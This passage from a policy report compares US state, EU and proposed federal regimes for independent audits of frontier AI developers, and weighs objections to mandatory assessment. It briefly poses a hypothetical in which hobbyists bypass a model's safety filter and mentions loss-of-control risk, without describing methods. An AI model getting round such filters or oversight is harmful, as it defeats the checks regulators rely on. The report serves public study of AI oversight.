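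Suppose an accounting firm audits an AI developer under the Illinois Act. The firm has contracted two AI safety specialists, because the law requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting such people. The auditors read the developer's framework and test logs in a locked room. In the framework, the developer promised that a second internal team would repeat every biology test, but the logs show that the team never did. The firm records a material deviation, and the developer publishes the redacted report within 30 days. The state's attorney general can sue for a fine of up to $1 million, or 0.05% of the developer's revenue, but the Act gives the attorney general no power to take the model off the market.

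If the second team had done its job, the auditor would have reported compliance, however dangerous the model was without its filter. European regulators could go further. Suppose the scientific panel hears that hobbyists have bypassed the filter and alerts the AI Office, which appoints its own experts to test the model. If the experts also bypass the filter, the Commission can require better safeguards or order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU, though people in Chicago could still use it. A developer that refused the experts access could be fined up to $60 million.

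### Federal proposals as of December 2026

Congress has not passed any of the proposals for national rules. Three come from its members and the fourth from Anthropic.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a long discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed IVOs, with $100 million a year authorised for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Licensed evaluators would also have been immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so they would have had less to lose by being careless. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the sponsors turned the core of the draft into a bill within seven weeks. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House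 referred the bill to committee on July 23.

Under the July version, IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department would assess large frontier developers every six months to verify that they were mitigating catastrophic risks. The bill would both license the assessors and require developers to use them, which no state has done. The government could suspend a model's development or deployment, and the federal framework would take precedence over new state laws on third-party auditing, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favours the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to that precedence and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

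Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version wouldn't override stronger state laws. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, an evaluator would have less to measure a developer against and might rely on the developer's own framework, as in Illinois.

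Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). The bill would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, according to Transformer. In September, Schiff had called for legislation requiring every AI company to accept "truly independent monitors" who could evaluate and report risks (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Under an approval system, officials could refuse a release because of a monitor's unfavourable finding, without first having to win a court case.

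Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published only an outline of their SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the group's one Republican, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. Transformer reports that government evaluators placed inside the companies would do this checking. They would be independent of the developer but not of the administration. The proposal would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, so an evaluator's warning might later count against a developer in court. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

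In October, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues add that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording wasn't precise enough.

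An inconclusive evaluation could delay a model's release under the MONITOR Act, which would require the developer to get approval. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove its case in court, so the same evaluation would allow the release. This difference could come up often, because evaluations of frontier models are frequently inconclusive, as Anthropic's test of influence campaigns was. The word "imminent" in the draft would make the government's case even harder to prove, because an outside evaluator can show that a model would help someone make a weapon but will rarely know that someone is about to use it that way.

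### Objections to mandatory assessment

Critics can fairly argue that assessment methods aren't ready to be required by law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase borrowed from accounting, but frontier AI safety has no such standards yet.

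The objection is weaker against compliance audits, because checking whether a team repeated a test doesn't require a mature science of testing. Supporters of IVOs also argue that fixed rules would be out of date almost immediately. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes would work better. Competition can produce new methods, but it also let banks choose lenient rating agencies. The proposal therefore depends heavily on holding verifiers accountable for outcomes, and if the outcome is a catastrophe, that accountability comes too late to prevent the harm.

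In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups proposed that the government set binding standards and require independent audits. Auditors could then check companies against those standards instead of the companies' own promises. Someone would still have to develop the standards, and they would be unlikely to last if Congress wrote them into a statute.

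The shortage of assessors looks less serious if only a few companies face the duty. METR's longer study at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If five developers each needed an assessment that size twice a year, the work would take 280 person-weeks a year, or about six people working full time. If each assessment covered four kinds of risk and took four times as long, it would take about 24 people. Finding 24 qualified people with no ties to the companies is harder. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that the networks and beliefs evaluators share with developers' staff could produce an ideological "monoculture". A mandate might draw in new people by guaranteeing them work, but in its first years it would mostly pay existing assessors.

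The government might not need private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry that has to start from scratch. But it also warns that any requirement to pass a test before release would be only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep up with releases. At CAISI's present size, an approval system would probably either delay models for months or approve them with little scrutiny.

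Cost matters mostly to smaller developers. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company that had just crossed the Illinois threshold, but only 0.004% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A mandate can therefore protect large firms from competition. Something similar happened after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when checks on internal financial controls burdened small listed companies most. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from having an outside auditor attest to those controls. Illinois's revenue threshold avoids the worst of this problem, and the EU code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help. However, an exemption also lets a small company with a dangerous model avoid the audit.

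False assurance is harder to guard against. An evaluator examines one version of a model under particular conditions, but the public may hear only that the company passed. Leading developers release a model about every two months, so five more could follow before the next annual audit. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a defined version, use and setting, with a public statement of its limits and a new review after any significant change. They also object that most of these laws focus on catastrophes, which could lead the public to think someone has checked AI for ordinary harms too. An Illinois auditor, for example, could give a developer a clean report even if its model was rejecting disabled job applicants, because the audit does not cover such harms.
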